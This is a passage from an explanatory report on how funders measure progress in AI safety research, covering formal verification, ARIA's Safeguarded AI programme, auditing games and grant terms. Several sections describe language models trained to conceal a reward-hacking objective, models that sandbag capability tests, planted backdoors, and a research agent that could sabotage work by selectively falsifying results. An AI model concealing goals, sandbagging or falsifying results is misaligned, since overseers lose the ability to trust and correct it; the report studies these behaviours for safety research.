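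A proof also applies only if its assumptions are true. Fisher and colleagues describe CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). An outside researcher tested compilers with randomly generated programs and found bugs in CompCert too, but they were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. He found none of the middle-stage errors that he found in every other compiler he tested.

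The precedent probably applies better to the software around an AI model than to the model itself. The seL4 core has about 10,000 lines of code. Its proof took 480,000 lines and 11 person-years, partly because it is hard to specify correct behaviour for such a program. Nobody has a comparable specification for a model that does what its users intend. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme also combines formal proof with a red team.

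### Auditing games

In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea of a sealed test to alignment. They trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model with auditing tools, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, because the model may reveal information there that it has learned to hide when it replies as itself.

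Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The organisers could not repeat the game with the same people, who now knew the answer.

Success also depends on the fault and on the auditors' access. A later game used models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Black-box access, which lets auditors question a model but not look inside it, was not enough to identify these models. A milestone based on an audit's success rate should therefore specify what access the auditors had.

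Other researchers made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human auditors with AI agents, first on the model from the 2025 game. AuditBench extended this to its 56 models, with 16 runs for each combination of model and tool. To reduce overfitting, Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using only models that had six of the 14 behaviours and the weaker training against disclosure.

While developing the tools, the researchers ran quick checks of whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour, but tools that did well on these checks often failed to help the agent. One tool let the agent prompt the model outside the usual chat format, and in two thirds of the runs the agent never used it. In another case, a summary of test conversations directly described a model that became more and more enthusiastic as it talked, but the agent misread this as flattery.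 A team could therefore meet a milestone for informative tools without making audits more successful. A funder who cares about audits should score the tool together with the person or agent who will use it.

AuditBench can no longer serve as a sealed test because its models, behaviours and training data are public, but a funder can reuse its method to build new models with different behaviours. Someone outside the research team can also grade the results more easily than in most alignment research, because they can compare the auditor's predictions with the known planted behaviour.

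### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Researchers plant flaws in models because the truth about natural misalignment is often unknown and other differences between models are hard to control, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out. But planting a flaw can leave traces, as Sheshadri and colleagues warned of their own models, and a detector may pick up the traces instead of the flaw.

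This can make a test too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow material, such as false facts or bad medical advice. An AI agent could identify the subject of the training much more accurately by comparing a model's activations before and after it than by questioning the model. TrojAI's testers saw a related effect in the weights. When they planted trojans by adjusting an existing model, a detector could compare the result with the original and look for odd changes. They therefore preferred to train models from scratch, but that was too expensive for language models.

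Planting a behaviour can also make a test too hard by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied released "model organisms", the field's term for models with a deliberately planted behaviour. These models follow a hidden rule when they decide, for example, whether to buy a car. Their original training had taught them to answer with a single yes or no. On average, they kept 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning.

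Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with a gentler method and compared how well interpretability tools could recover the hidden rule. The logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate activations as if they were its final output, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a separate set of 19 models with other planted quirks, its success also rose with the models' general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are correlations, and 19 models is a small sample, but they suggest that a funder could reject a useful tool because the test models had weak general abilities.

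The paper's remedy is to blend the trained model with the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The planted behaviour has its full strength at q = 1 and disappears at q = 0. A test builder can lower q until the model still shows the behaviour but is otherwise close to normal. This makes the model more realistic apart from the flaw, but Wang and colleagues measure realism by similarity to the original model, so a model could score perfectly and still have a flaw unlike any that ordinary training produces.

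The gap may be particularly wide for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that standard training of this kind shapes what a model does but not what it believes. A model that gives a false answer whenever it sees a certain password may have learned a reflex without planning to mislead anyone. A detector that catches the reflex might miss a model that lies because it has worked out that lying will help it.

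Natural flaws also appear in the supposedly clean cases. TrojAI's testers found that ordinary models can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which attackers could exploit much like a planted trigger. Detectors flagged some of these models, and the flags were scored as false alarms. AuditBench has the same problem, because its base model had quirks and an auditor who reports one gets no credit. Reviewers should therefore examine the false alarms in a sealed test, since some may be real flaws.

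### The limits of secrecy

A sealed test stops a team from tuning its method to particular cases, choosing a model on which the method looks good, or grading its own work. If submissions are limited and the holdout set is fresh, it also exposes most scores that were due to luck. It does not stop a team from exploiting traces of how the builders made the cases, because those traces appear in both the public and hidden cases.

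Sealing a test set does not make its cases representative. In TrojAI's April 2024 round, a trojaned model was included only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. A real attacker might accept a lower rate, because a trigger that works occasionally can still do harm if many people use the model. The testers later ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did roughly as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, using less reliable triggers lowered the typical ROC-AUC by less than 0.05, so nobody could have predicted the size of the loss from the official scores.

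Such a fault can be harder to notice when the test is secret, because the researchers who know the method best cannot inspect the hidden cases. A funder can pay an independent expert to review a sample before the test begins, and can publish the cases once the round is over. It can also ask the builders to run the winning detectors on models they rejected. TrojAI had 28,235 leftover models, more than it used in its official rounds. Some had failed the entry criteria and others were surplus, and the testers used such models for the checks on weaker triggers.

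## Milestones in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Even a well-sealed test covers only a sample of what a system might do. In 2024 ARIA started Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme due to end in late 2027, to find out whether AI systems could come with mathematical proofs that cover every case in a defined range. ARIA chose very different ways to measure the work of its theorists, software developers and machine-learning researchers. In 2025 it cancelled an £18m award before choosing a winner, because AI models were improving faster than it had expected.

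### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the first Programme Director, set out the original idea in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's founding thesis. He began with the weaknesses of the usual safety checks. Red teams work slowly and cannot try everything. Evaluations leave out the other questions that users will ask, and the larger programs that will call the model many times. An evaluation in effect checks only that the share of unsafe answers stays within a limit, p:

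(unsafe answers) / (answers tested) ≤ p

Dalrymple wanted a limit that holds for every plausible situation in which the system might start. In its first call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the agency also allowed for uncertainty about the world itself:

P(harm in M) ≤ ε, for every model M in a class

Here M is a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, and ε is the level of risk that society accepts. The class contains many models because nobody knows exactly how the surroundings behave.

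A gatekeeper would enforce this limit. Suppose an AI system is to balance an electricity grid. Engineers work with AI assistants to write a model of demand and line failures, along with a specification, such as a maximum probability of a blackout in the next hour. A powerful AI system, kept in a secure environment, then trains a controller and writes a proof certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets the specification within the model. A small program checks the certificate. The gatekeeper lets the controller act only if the check succeeds; otherwise, a simpler backup controller takes over. People need to trust the checker, the model and the specification, but not the AI system that wrote the certificate.

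A certificate can be far shorter than the behaviour it covers. For example, a drone might have to stay within 2 metres of the centre of a corridor. Every second, its controller halves its distance from the centre, x, and the wind then moves it by up to 1 metre. Its next distance is at most x/2 + 1, which is no more than 2 whenever x is no more than 2. A drone that starts within 2 metres of the centre therefore always stays within that distance, so this one inequality covers infinitely many flights. For a realistic controller, an AI system may have to search for a long time to find such an argument, but a checker can still confirm it quickly.

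ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas. The first would develop the theory and tools, the second would adapt AI models to use them, and the third would apply the results in industry. By the end, Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field where AI improved on existing operations in both performance and robustness, and where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Beyond that, he hoped for a scientific consensus that AI with safety guarantees could make humanity safe within 15 years while delivering more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. A funder can test whether the demonstration succeeds, but could not use a milestone to establish the consensus.

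### Theory: proofs and peer ratings

The theory teams had to develop languages in which people and AI systems could write world models, specifications and proofs. In April 2024 ARIA offered up to £3.5m for 10 to 16 projects in the first year. It funded, among others, Nicola Gambino of the University of Manchester to work on a unified semantics, a single mathematical account of what statements in these languages mean.

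Applicants had to define their problem with several formal criteria that a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical arguments step by step) could in principle check. They also had to identify which of these criteria earlier work failed to meet, which provides a baseline. ARIA described the theory work as "not primarily driven by particular figures of merit". In its example of a suitable target, a team succeeds if it can prove three stated properties of a mathematical construction.

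Teams had to state a date only for the case in which the answer turned out to be positive. This is reasonable, because a team cannot schedule the discovery that the property it hoped to prove is false. But it also means that a late team can plausibly blame the problem for the delay. ARIA expected some problem statements to turn out wrong or intractable, and it let teams change course after talking to the Programme Director and probably to other teams.

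A team could meet a target like this without much progress by choosing properties that are easy to prove or that nobody needs. ARIA guarded against this by looking at uptake. It planned to survey all funded teams confidentially twice a year, asking whether theory teams were using one another's results and how well each team collaborated. It would also consider whether people outside the programme were excited about the work.

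ARIA hoped that these answers would approximate each team's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a joint result. A member's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the members could join. Suppose team A's language is worth 2 alone, team B's proof method is worth nothing alone, and together they are worth 10. If A joins first, A adds 2 and B adds 8. If B joins first, B adds 0 and A adds 10. The averages are 6 for A and 4 for B, so B gets credit even though its method is worth nothing without A's language.

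This describes the purpose of theory well, but a survey only collects opinions on whether a theory serves that purpose. In a group of 10 to 16 teams, members know one another and have reason to rate each other's work generously, and a fashionable framework may attract more users than a better one. ARIA suggested that it might later count how many of the application teams' test problems a method could handle, or measure how concisely a language could describe them, but it called such measures speculative at that stage.

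### Tooling: requirements that users accept

The tooling teams were to build software that stores and checks models and proofs, and interfaces for engineers to write and review them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the February 2025 funding call, offered £14.2m to between three and six teams. The software work would last 27 months and the interface work 30 months, with a go/no-go decision for both after 12 months.

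For that decision, ARIA would judge the software teams on how thoroughly they had collected and defined the theorists' requirements. The interface teams would have to identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. Over the full period, the software would have to meet its users' requirements, and other teams in the programme would review the interfaces for relevance, usefulness and performance. Teams also proposed quarterly milestones, which ARIA would use to decide whether to continue, redirect or end a project.

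A requirements document is close to an activity milestone, because a team can write one without solving any hard software problem. Sign-off by future users makes it a better test, since they will suffer if it is wrong. But people who have never used such software may not know what they need, and ARIA expected that some requirements would become clear only during the project. Sign-off at month 12 can therefore reveal that a team has misunderstood its users, but it provides little evidence that the finished software will be fast enough to check a large proof.

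### Applications: harder problems and existing controllers

The application teams had to learn what customers in a sector needed, design simplified test problems "on a spectrum of complexity", and eventually demonstrate deployable systems. Nine research teams took part in this area, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), and Oxford researchers led two major projects.

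Testing on problems of increasing size matters because proofs can suddenly become impractical. Suppose a method needs one minute to verify a controller for a grid with 10 substations, and each extra substation doubles the time. Verifying 30 substations would take 2²⁰ minutes, or about two years, which a milestone on the small grid alone would not reveal.

The comparison with existing operations rules out another easy way to pass. A controller that switches off the whole grid will never overload a line, so it satisfies a specification that mentions only overloads. But it would fail the comparison, because ARIA wanted gains in performance as well as robustness.

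The early work was mainly preparatory. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. This was useful, but the team needed a working system before anyone could compare it with how companies manage their supply chains now.

### The machine-learning award

In April 2025 ARIA opened a competition for £18m, the largest single grant in these calls. One non-profit organisation would receive the money to adapt AI models to four tasks: building world models, reasoning consistently with them, verifying safety, and training controllers that can pass verification (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*, 2025). Up to five teams would first share £1m to develop detailed proposals over three and a half months, but others could still compete for the main grant. ARIA reserved the right to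 fund none of the applicants.

It left the choice of metrics to the applicants, because it did not know which approaches would work. They had to do three things:

- propose quantitative metrics for each of the four tasks
- measure a baseline for each metric with off-the-shelf tools
- forecast how the metrics would change over two years, both through their own work and through general improvements in AI, assuming no slowdown

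ARIA encouraged applicants to list many research directions and told them to expect to drop most of them. In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), its June call for the main grant, ARIA asked for draft technical milestones, which it would finalise with the winner at the start of the project. Applicants had up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for questions about running and governing the new organisation. They also needed outside commitments of at least £3.6m, or 20% of ARIA's grant.

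Letting applicants choose the metrics makes use of their knowledge, but they can also choose ones on which they expect to do well. ARIA could correct for that when it finalised the milestones. The forecast requirement is more unusual, since few of the milestones discussed so far account for a baseline that rises by itself.

Applicants also had to fit their plans around hand-overs between the different parts of the programme:

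| Date | Planned hand-over |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation signs off the tooling teams' first requirements |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the application areas to between two and four |
| September 2026 | The theory teams give the tooling teams a full specification of the new languages |
| August or September 2027 | The tooling teams finish their software, and the machine-learning organisation takes over its maintenance |
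| End of 2027 | The application teams deliver deployable products or real pilots |

Most of these milestones had a recipient who would notice a poor delivery, but the schedule was tight. The tooling teams' first requirements were due four months before the theorists finished defining the languages, and the tooling teams would then have about a year to implement them. The machine-learning organisation would have to approve the requirements after only a few months in its funded form.

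### A worked moving baseline

A hypothetical example shows why the forecast matters. Suppose a team measures the share of a fixed set of safety problems for which an AI system finds a valid proof. Off-the-shelf models solve 40% when the project starts, and those available two years later would solve 65% without the project. The team's system solves 70%.

total gain = 70 − 40 = 30 points

gain from general AI progress = 65 − 40 = 25 points

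gain from the project = 70 − 65 = 5 points

Measuring against the starting score makes the project's gain look six times as large as it is. If the project cost £18m, each point it really gained cost £3.6m, not £0.6m. The gain can also be expressed as a lead in time. If general models improve steadily by 12.5 points a year, they would reach 70% about five months after the project does. That lead may be worth a great deal for an urgent safety problem but very little for a tool that nobody will use for several years.

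The 65% for general models has to be forecast when the project begins. If they would actually have reached 60%, the project added 10 points, and if they would have reached 75%, the project fell behind them. A two-year forecast can easily be off by 10 points, which is twice the effect the funder wants to measure. Applicants also have a reason to forecast slow general progress, because it makes their own contribution look larger.

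A funder can replace the forecast with a measurement at the end. It runs the best off-the-shelf models of the day on the same sealed problems, with a separate group making a serious effort to get good results from them. Chance still matters. If the test has 200 problems and the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 points, almost as large as the 5-point lead. The funder would need several times as many problems to be reasonably sure that the project had added anything.

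General models already do well on some relevant tasks. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later call, cites a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications for which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs with proofs of correctness. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in Verus, another such system, and 27% in the proof assistant Lean. A project on the Dafny tasks could improve the success rate by at most 18 percentage points.

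### Why ARIA cancelled the award

Applications closed on 1 October 2025, and ARIA planned to notify the winner in November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that month, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. He pointed to METR's time horizons, which had also exceeded expectations for the last four or five models. He now expected many of the capabilities the award was meant to develop to arrive soon without it, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable to him.

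According to Dalrymple, it had not occurred to him that he could stop so close to the deadline. He mentioned to Nora Ammann, the programme's Technical Specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select no team. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision on a call.

No project had started, so none had missed a milestone. ARIA acted on its own estimate of the moving baseline, the same quantity it had asked applicants to forecast. METR's time horizons gave that estimate some support, but they measure performance on software tasks. They are better evidence that general models will soon write programs and prove them correct than that they will soon model an epidemic or a power grid.

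ARIA can still check whether it was right to cancel. Teams that completed their applications had to propose metrics and measure off-the-shelf baselines for all four tasks. Rerunning some of these baselines with the models available at the end of 2027 would cost little compared with £18m. If general models had improved as Dalrymple expected, the cancellation would look well judged. If they had stalled on world-modelling, ARIA would know that it had left that gap open.

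Ammann became Programme Director after Dalrymple moved to an advisory role. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that ARIA moved the £18m into the tooling area to widen its scope and speed it up. The original tooling call was for £14.2m. The thesis also renumbers the programme, so that "TA2", which used to mean machine learning, now means applications.

ARIA also changed the programme's applications, dropping a planned second round on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as a grid, and moving the focus to cybersecurity. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* web page that AI companies had made high-risk models openly available sooner than it had projected, so the original plan for showing a safer way to offer AI had lost part of its purpose.

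These changes undid most of the hand-over schedule. The organisation that was to sign off the requirements in May 2026 and maintain the software from 2027 would never exist, and ARIA had dropped the round in which application areas were to be narrowed. The theorists' language specification, due in September 2026, could still go ahead. ARIA kept the existing contracts and objectives for theory and tooling, but the requirements milestone would be meaningful only if another user took over the approval.

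### Cybersecurity in eight-week sprints

In the May 2026 call, ARIA offered £20m for software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" roughly £2.5m to £3.5m each to build the software. A red team, required to be from a different organisation, would receive £2m to £3m to attack it.

Work runs in eight-week cycles. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification under a stated threat model, which describes what an attacker can do. The red team can watch this work. It then attacks the component for one week and delivers a report, including a reproducible demonstration of any successful attack. In the last week, the blue team reviews the findings and agrees its next target with ARIA. The projects run from September 2026 to the end of November 2027, which is enough time for at most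 eight cycles.

One of ARIA's example targets is the part of a server that handles SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in remotely. A team might prove that no message from the network can corrupt the server's memory, and that nobody gets a session without completing a valid login. Another example is a runtime for AI agents in which each agent can use only the files, tools and network connections it has been explicitly granted. The proof would show that a hijacked agent cannot exceed those permissions, but would not cover what the agent does within them.

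Short cycles reduce how far ahead ARIA must predict the moving baseline. A target that seems ambitious in September may be routine by the following spring, so ARIA resets the difficulty every two months, when it approves the next target. However, scores from different cycles are not comparable, because each team works on a new target. ARIA could recover some comparability by giving an off-the-shelf AI agent the same component and specification for the same six weeks. The difference between the agent's score and the team's would show what the team's own methods contribute.

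The blue team also helps to choose each target, and may prefer one it expects to verify easily. ARIA's success criteria guard against this by including whether the component secures something important, whether the threat model is realistic, and whether AI let the team do something it could not otherwise have done in the time. ARIA will also consider how well the system survives the red team and how likely people are to adopt it. Only the proof check gives a yes or no, while the other criteria rely on judgement and the call sets no thresholds for them.

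A week of attacks is short compared with the six weeks the HACMS red team had for the hardened quadcopter. ARIA's red team can watch the work as it develops, which helps, but in the call ARIA expected it to handle three to five blue teams at once. ARIA has since announced eight cybersecurity projects with £22m in total funding. If one red team still covers them all, it will have less than one working day per system in each attack week. Finding no weakness would then be little evidence that a system is secure, unless the red team had also shown that it could break an ordinary, unverified version in the same time.

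ARIA's programme page lists targets such as containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. It includes no results from the sprints, so it is too early to say whether AI reduces the effort of such proofs enough to make them practical. New applicants can still join. The funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, gives a cut-off of 31 October 2026 for the current batch, with quarterly reviews planned after that.

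### How a proof can mislead

Dalrymple argues that proofs give AI systems feedback that is much harder to "reward hack" than ordinary tests. A program can pass a set of tests by handling only those cases, but a valid proof has to cover all cases. A small program checks each step of the proof, regardless of how it was found. A million failed attempts therefore don't weaken the one that succeeds, whereas on a leaderboard every extra attempt raises the chance of a lucky score.

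An advantage of a sound proof checker is that agents would gain nothing by changing one prediction at a time to work out the answers, as some did in Anthropic's experiments. The remaining weaknesses lie in what the team decides to prove.

A careless specification for a sorting program might require only that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof that it does is short and valid. An AI system rewarded for verified programs would probably find such a program quickly. The specification must also require that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input. Most programmers would spot this omission, but a similar gap in the specification of a login system with hundreds of possible states could go unnoticed for years.

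The model of the world can be wrong too. The drone's proof assumed that the wind moves it by at most 1 metre a second. If the real limit is 1.5 metres, a drone that starts at the centre can be 1.5 metres away after one second and 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25 metres away after two, which is outside its corridor. The proof is still correct, but only under its assumption about the wind.

Engineers can allow for stronger wind, but the drone then needs a wider corridor. With this controller, the drone stays within twice the maximum wind movement, so if the wind can move it up to 3 metres, the corridor must extend 6 metres to each side. A guarantee that covers more possible conditions is more trustworthy, but it forces the system to be more cautious or makes the proof fail. A team under pressure to deliver a proof therefore has a reason to assume weaker wind than the drone may face.

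A proof checker can itself contain errors. ARIA suggests a verified proof checker as one target for its teams, because AI systems that search for proofs will tend to find any mistake that lets an invalid proof through.

ARIA acknowledges in its 2026 call that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may leave out real attacks, and assumptions about the underlying system may fail in use. It hired a red team for that reason, and it requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them. The call excludes attacks that rely on deceiving people, misconfigured systems or compromised suppliers. ARIA cites an estimate that the remaining attacks account for 30% to 40% of the cost of cybercrime, so even perfect proofs would not prevent most of that cost.

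As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the tooling work is to help people audit them. A funder could also score the specifications, which a successful proof check does not do. Outsiders would write programs that are wrong in ways users would care about, including some that do nothing, and count how many each specification rejects.

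### Objections to guaranteed safety

Dalrymple built the three original technical areas around objections to the approach, which is often called guaranteed safe AI. Critics hold that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. Even if someone could, they say, training an AI system that provably meets the specification would cost too much to be competitive. They also argue that companies would still choose ordinary AI if such systems existed.

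On specification, Dalrymple replies that experts in a field could write and refine models of their own systems with the right tools, and that the models could combine many sources of uncertainty. This is plausible for a power grid, where engineers already use mathematical models and agree about what a blackout is. It is much less plausible for a general assistant that talks to millions of people, because the harm may depend on what a listener believes or does next. Dalrymple's proposal covers only specific tasks, so the objection is more a limit on extending the proposal than a refutation of it.

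ARIA intended the machine-learning award to answer the objection about cost by using simulation to train a verified controller that would outperform uncertified ones. After the cancellation, the answer depends on the expectation that general models will acquire the necessary skills. The benchmark of verified programs supports this expectation for software but not for physical systems.

The objection about adoption has become stronger. Ammann considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than it seemed in 2024, and ARIA no longer bases its plans on one. She replies that verified software can still make society more resilient, since a hospital or a power company benefits from a secure component whether or not AI companies accept a gatekeeper. This is a good argument for the new programme, but making it means giving up much of the original claim, which was about controlling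 what powerful AI systems do.

### Whether ARIA kept the parts that are easiest to measure

Progress in cybersecurity is easier to measure than progress towards a safer power grid or a better drug supply chain. Software has a defined boundary, many protocols have public standards for how they should behave, and a red team can try to break a component within a week. Dalrymple cited faster feedback as one of his reasons for the shift to cybersecurity. The parts that ARIA dropped, such as pilots with industrial customers and AI that models complex physical systems, would have taken longer to produce results, and those results would have been easier to dispute.

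The budget suggests that ARIA did not choose work simply because it was easy to measure. ARIA moved its £18m into tooling, which it judges partly by user reviews, and kept the theory work, which uses peer surveys. Both are among the hardest parts of the programme to score. ARIA also had reasons for its choice of application that were unrelated to measurement. It argues that AI is making cyberattacks cheaper, and cites Claude Mythos Preview's discovery of a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

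On balance, progress became easier to measure in the applications, where the programme must produce its evidence, but the foundations remained as difficult to assess as before. Good results in cybersecurity may be mistaken for an answer to the original question. A verified firewall can limit the damage a misbehaving AI system does to other computers, but it does not show that anyone can specify safe behaviour for the AI system itself.

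The new plan also depends on alignment research, because its AI agents help write specifications as well as proofs, and a proof checker cannot detect when an agent has left something important out of a specification. Ammann lists as an open question whether developers can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. She intends to keep monitoring this, but the published calls include no milestone for it.

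## How funders and AI companies attach money and decisions to milestones

ARIA steers its teams with quarterly milestones and scheduled reviews. Among other funders of alignment research, one checks progress every month and can reclaim its money, while some barely mention milestones in their published guidance. AI companies also set dated safety goals for themselves and usually grade their own results. Evidence from the life sciences suggests that strict funding terms can push researchers towards projects that are less likely to fail, but this evidence applies only partly to AI.

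### What funders ask for after an award

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in July 2025 with a coalition that now includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27m to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. DSIT, the government department that funds AISI, has published a template agreement for the grants it pays directly, but other coalition members may set different terms.

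Under DSIT's terms, the team reports every month, and DSIT reviews the grant monthly. A payment schedule lists deliverables and an amount for each instalment, and DSIT pays a claim only once it is satisfied that the team has delivered the work and already paid for it. If DSIT thinks progress towards the agreed measures is unsatisfactory, it can suspend payments, reduce or end the grant, or demand back money it has already paid. It must first give the team a reasonable chance to fix any problem that DSIT considers fixable.

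The agreement gives much less detail about what a milestone should contain. Its table has three columns, for the milestone, the measure and the frequency of measurement in weeks. It has no column for a threshold, a baseline or an outside tester, though a careful team could include these in the measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists papers, code, experiments and prototypes as acceptable deliverables, so a team could fill the whole schedule with activity milestones. Payment depends on submitting milestone-based reports, which a team can do whether its results are good or bad.

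DSIT's opinion of "satisfactory progress" therefore matters more than any score. DSIT can also redefine the measures after a review, whereas the team is not allowed to change the funded activities. The power to redefine measures helps when one turns out to be flawed or a baseline rises during the project, but it also means a team cannot be sure which results DSIT will judge it on six months later.

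When AISI chooses projects, a research sponsor helps each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal, but a separate panel assesses it so that the sponsor cannot argue for a project they helped to design. This separation weakens after the award, when the fund that chose the project also judges its success. The sponsor typically holds monthly calls with the team, and according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the Alignment Project's own staff decide whether the final report meets the agreed outcomes.

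Strict payment terms also affect who can take part. UK AISI used to pay grantees of its Challenge Fund, another grant scheme, only when they had finished. It switched to monthly payments in arrears after hearing from potential applicants, partly to ease cash flow for smaller organisations. A team that spends £50,000 a month on a six-month project would have to cover the full £300,000 itself if the funder paid at the end. Under DSIT's monthly terms, the team must claim by the tenth working day of the next month, and DSIT then has 30 days from approval to pay. Even if DSIT approves the claim immediately, the team could spend about £120,000 before any money arrives. A university can usually cover that, but a group of two researchers probably cannot. AISI considers one advance payment in exceptional cases.

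Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a looser arrangement. The charity funds multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants. Each team submits an annual narrative and financial report, and the next year's money depends on the project's progress against goals the team set in its proposal. This amounts to an annual go/no-go decision without a fixed pass mark. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call offered up to $5m over one to three years.

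Annual renewal makes hiring harder, because a team cannot safely promise a researcher three years of pay from a one-year grant. Schmidt Sciences will pay several years in advance for specific posts when a university is legally required to have the money before it advertises them. A researcher at a university without such a rule has less security, and may be less willing to start a project that will look unsuccessful after 12 months.

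Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, relies more on choosing good projects at the start. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40m for technical AI safety research, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5m. It listed 21 research areas, marked the highest priorities, and set a high bar for others, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and larger requests led to further discussion of the funder's doubts. The guidance for applicants makes payment conditional only on a legal check, and any reporting duties would appear in the individual grant agreement.

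Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150m in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Because its grant terms aren't public, outsiders cannot tell how often the funder stops a grant early or what persuades it to renew one.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants to individuals and groups working on risks from AI. In its payout reports, fund managers explain why they chose particular grants and what they expected from them at the time. The payout reports don't set technical milestones or show whether the work succeeded. Leaving these out may be sensible for a six-month grant to one person. A researcher who spends one day a month on reporting gives up about 5% of the funded time, and the funder also has to read the researcher's reports.

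None of these funders publishes a scheme that pays only for technical results. DSIT comes closest, but it reimburses costs, so a team that exceeds its target earns nothing extra. ARIA adjusts its requirements to the size of the award and may excuse a small project from providing a detailed plan or a risk register. It also tells teams it treats a failed experiment as learning. A funder can keep that promise more easily if the agreement specifies how a well-run experiment with a negative result will count.

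### Working backwards from a safety argument

Most of these funders ask researchers to propose goals. AISI's alignment team has also developed a way to derive goals from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team drafts a safety case before anyone can complete it, and the gaps become research problems that AISI can work on itself or fund others to solve. Engineers already use safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, though they normally write them about systems they know how to build.

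*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. People may be unable to check the agent's work directly if it is more capable than they are. Debate is a proposed solution in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge may be able to pick the right answer even if they could not find it alone.

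The sketch trains the agent through debate and continues training during use. Its conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent does not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Each claim depends on further results, some of which are missing. The second claim, for example, is false if a dishonest debater can win. A dishonest debater could do this by breaking an argument into so many steps that the honest opponent knows it contains an error but cannot find it with any feasible amount of computing. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A model might also avoid trying honest strategies during training, so that training never rewards them. The sketch therefore needs a guarantee that the model explores enough of its options.

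Some of these gaps make good milestones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives new rules for debate and proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Other mathematicians can check the proof, and it has a clear place in the safety case, which a benchmark score rarely has. But the proof requires a stability assumption, which roughly means that the final answer must not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities of the smaller claims.

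A funder who had asked for "a debate protocol that solves the obfuscated arguments problem" would have to decide whether this result qualifies. The result nearly solves the problem if many important questions satisfy its assumption, but if few do, the proof assumes away the difficulty. When writing the milestone, the funder could specify a class of questions and ask a separate group to estimate how many satisfy the assumption.

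Other gaps are harder to turn into milestones. Researchers can measure whether debate training makes today's models more accurate than ordinary training with human feedback does. But the second claim concerns systems that people cannot reliably check, and a test with known answers covers only questions that someone can check. Good results on such a test would raise confidence in the claim but not establish it.

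The fourth claim depends on where a company uses the agent as well as on how it behaves. An agent that gives false results 1% of the time will give 100 of them in 10,000 tasks. If these fall at random, repeating some of the work will probably expose the problem before it does much damage. If the agent can choose which results to falsify, it might save all 100 for the experiments that matter most. A milestone for this claim should therefore test the company's checking procedures against errors that an adversary has deliberately placed.

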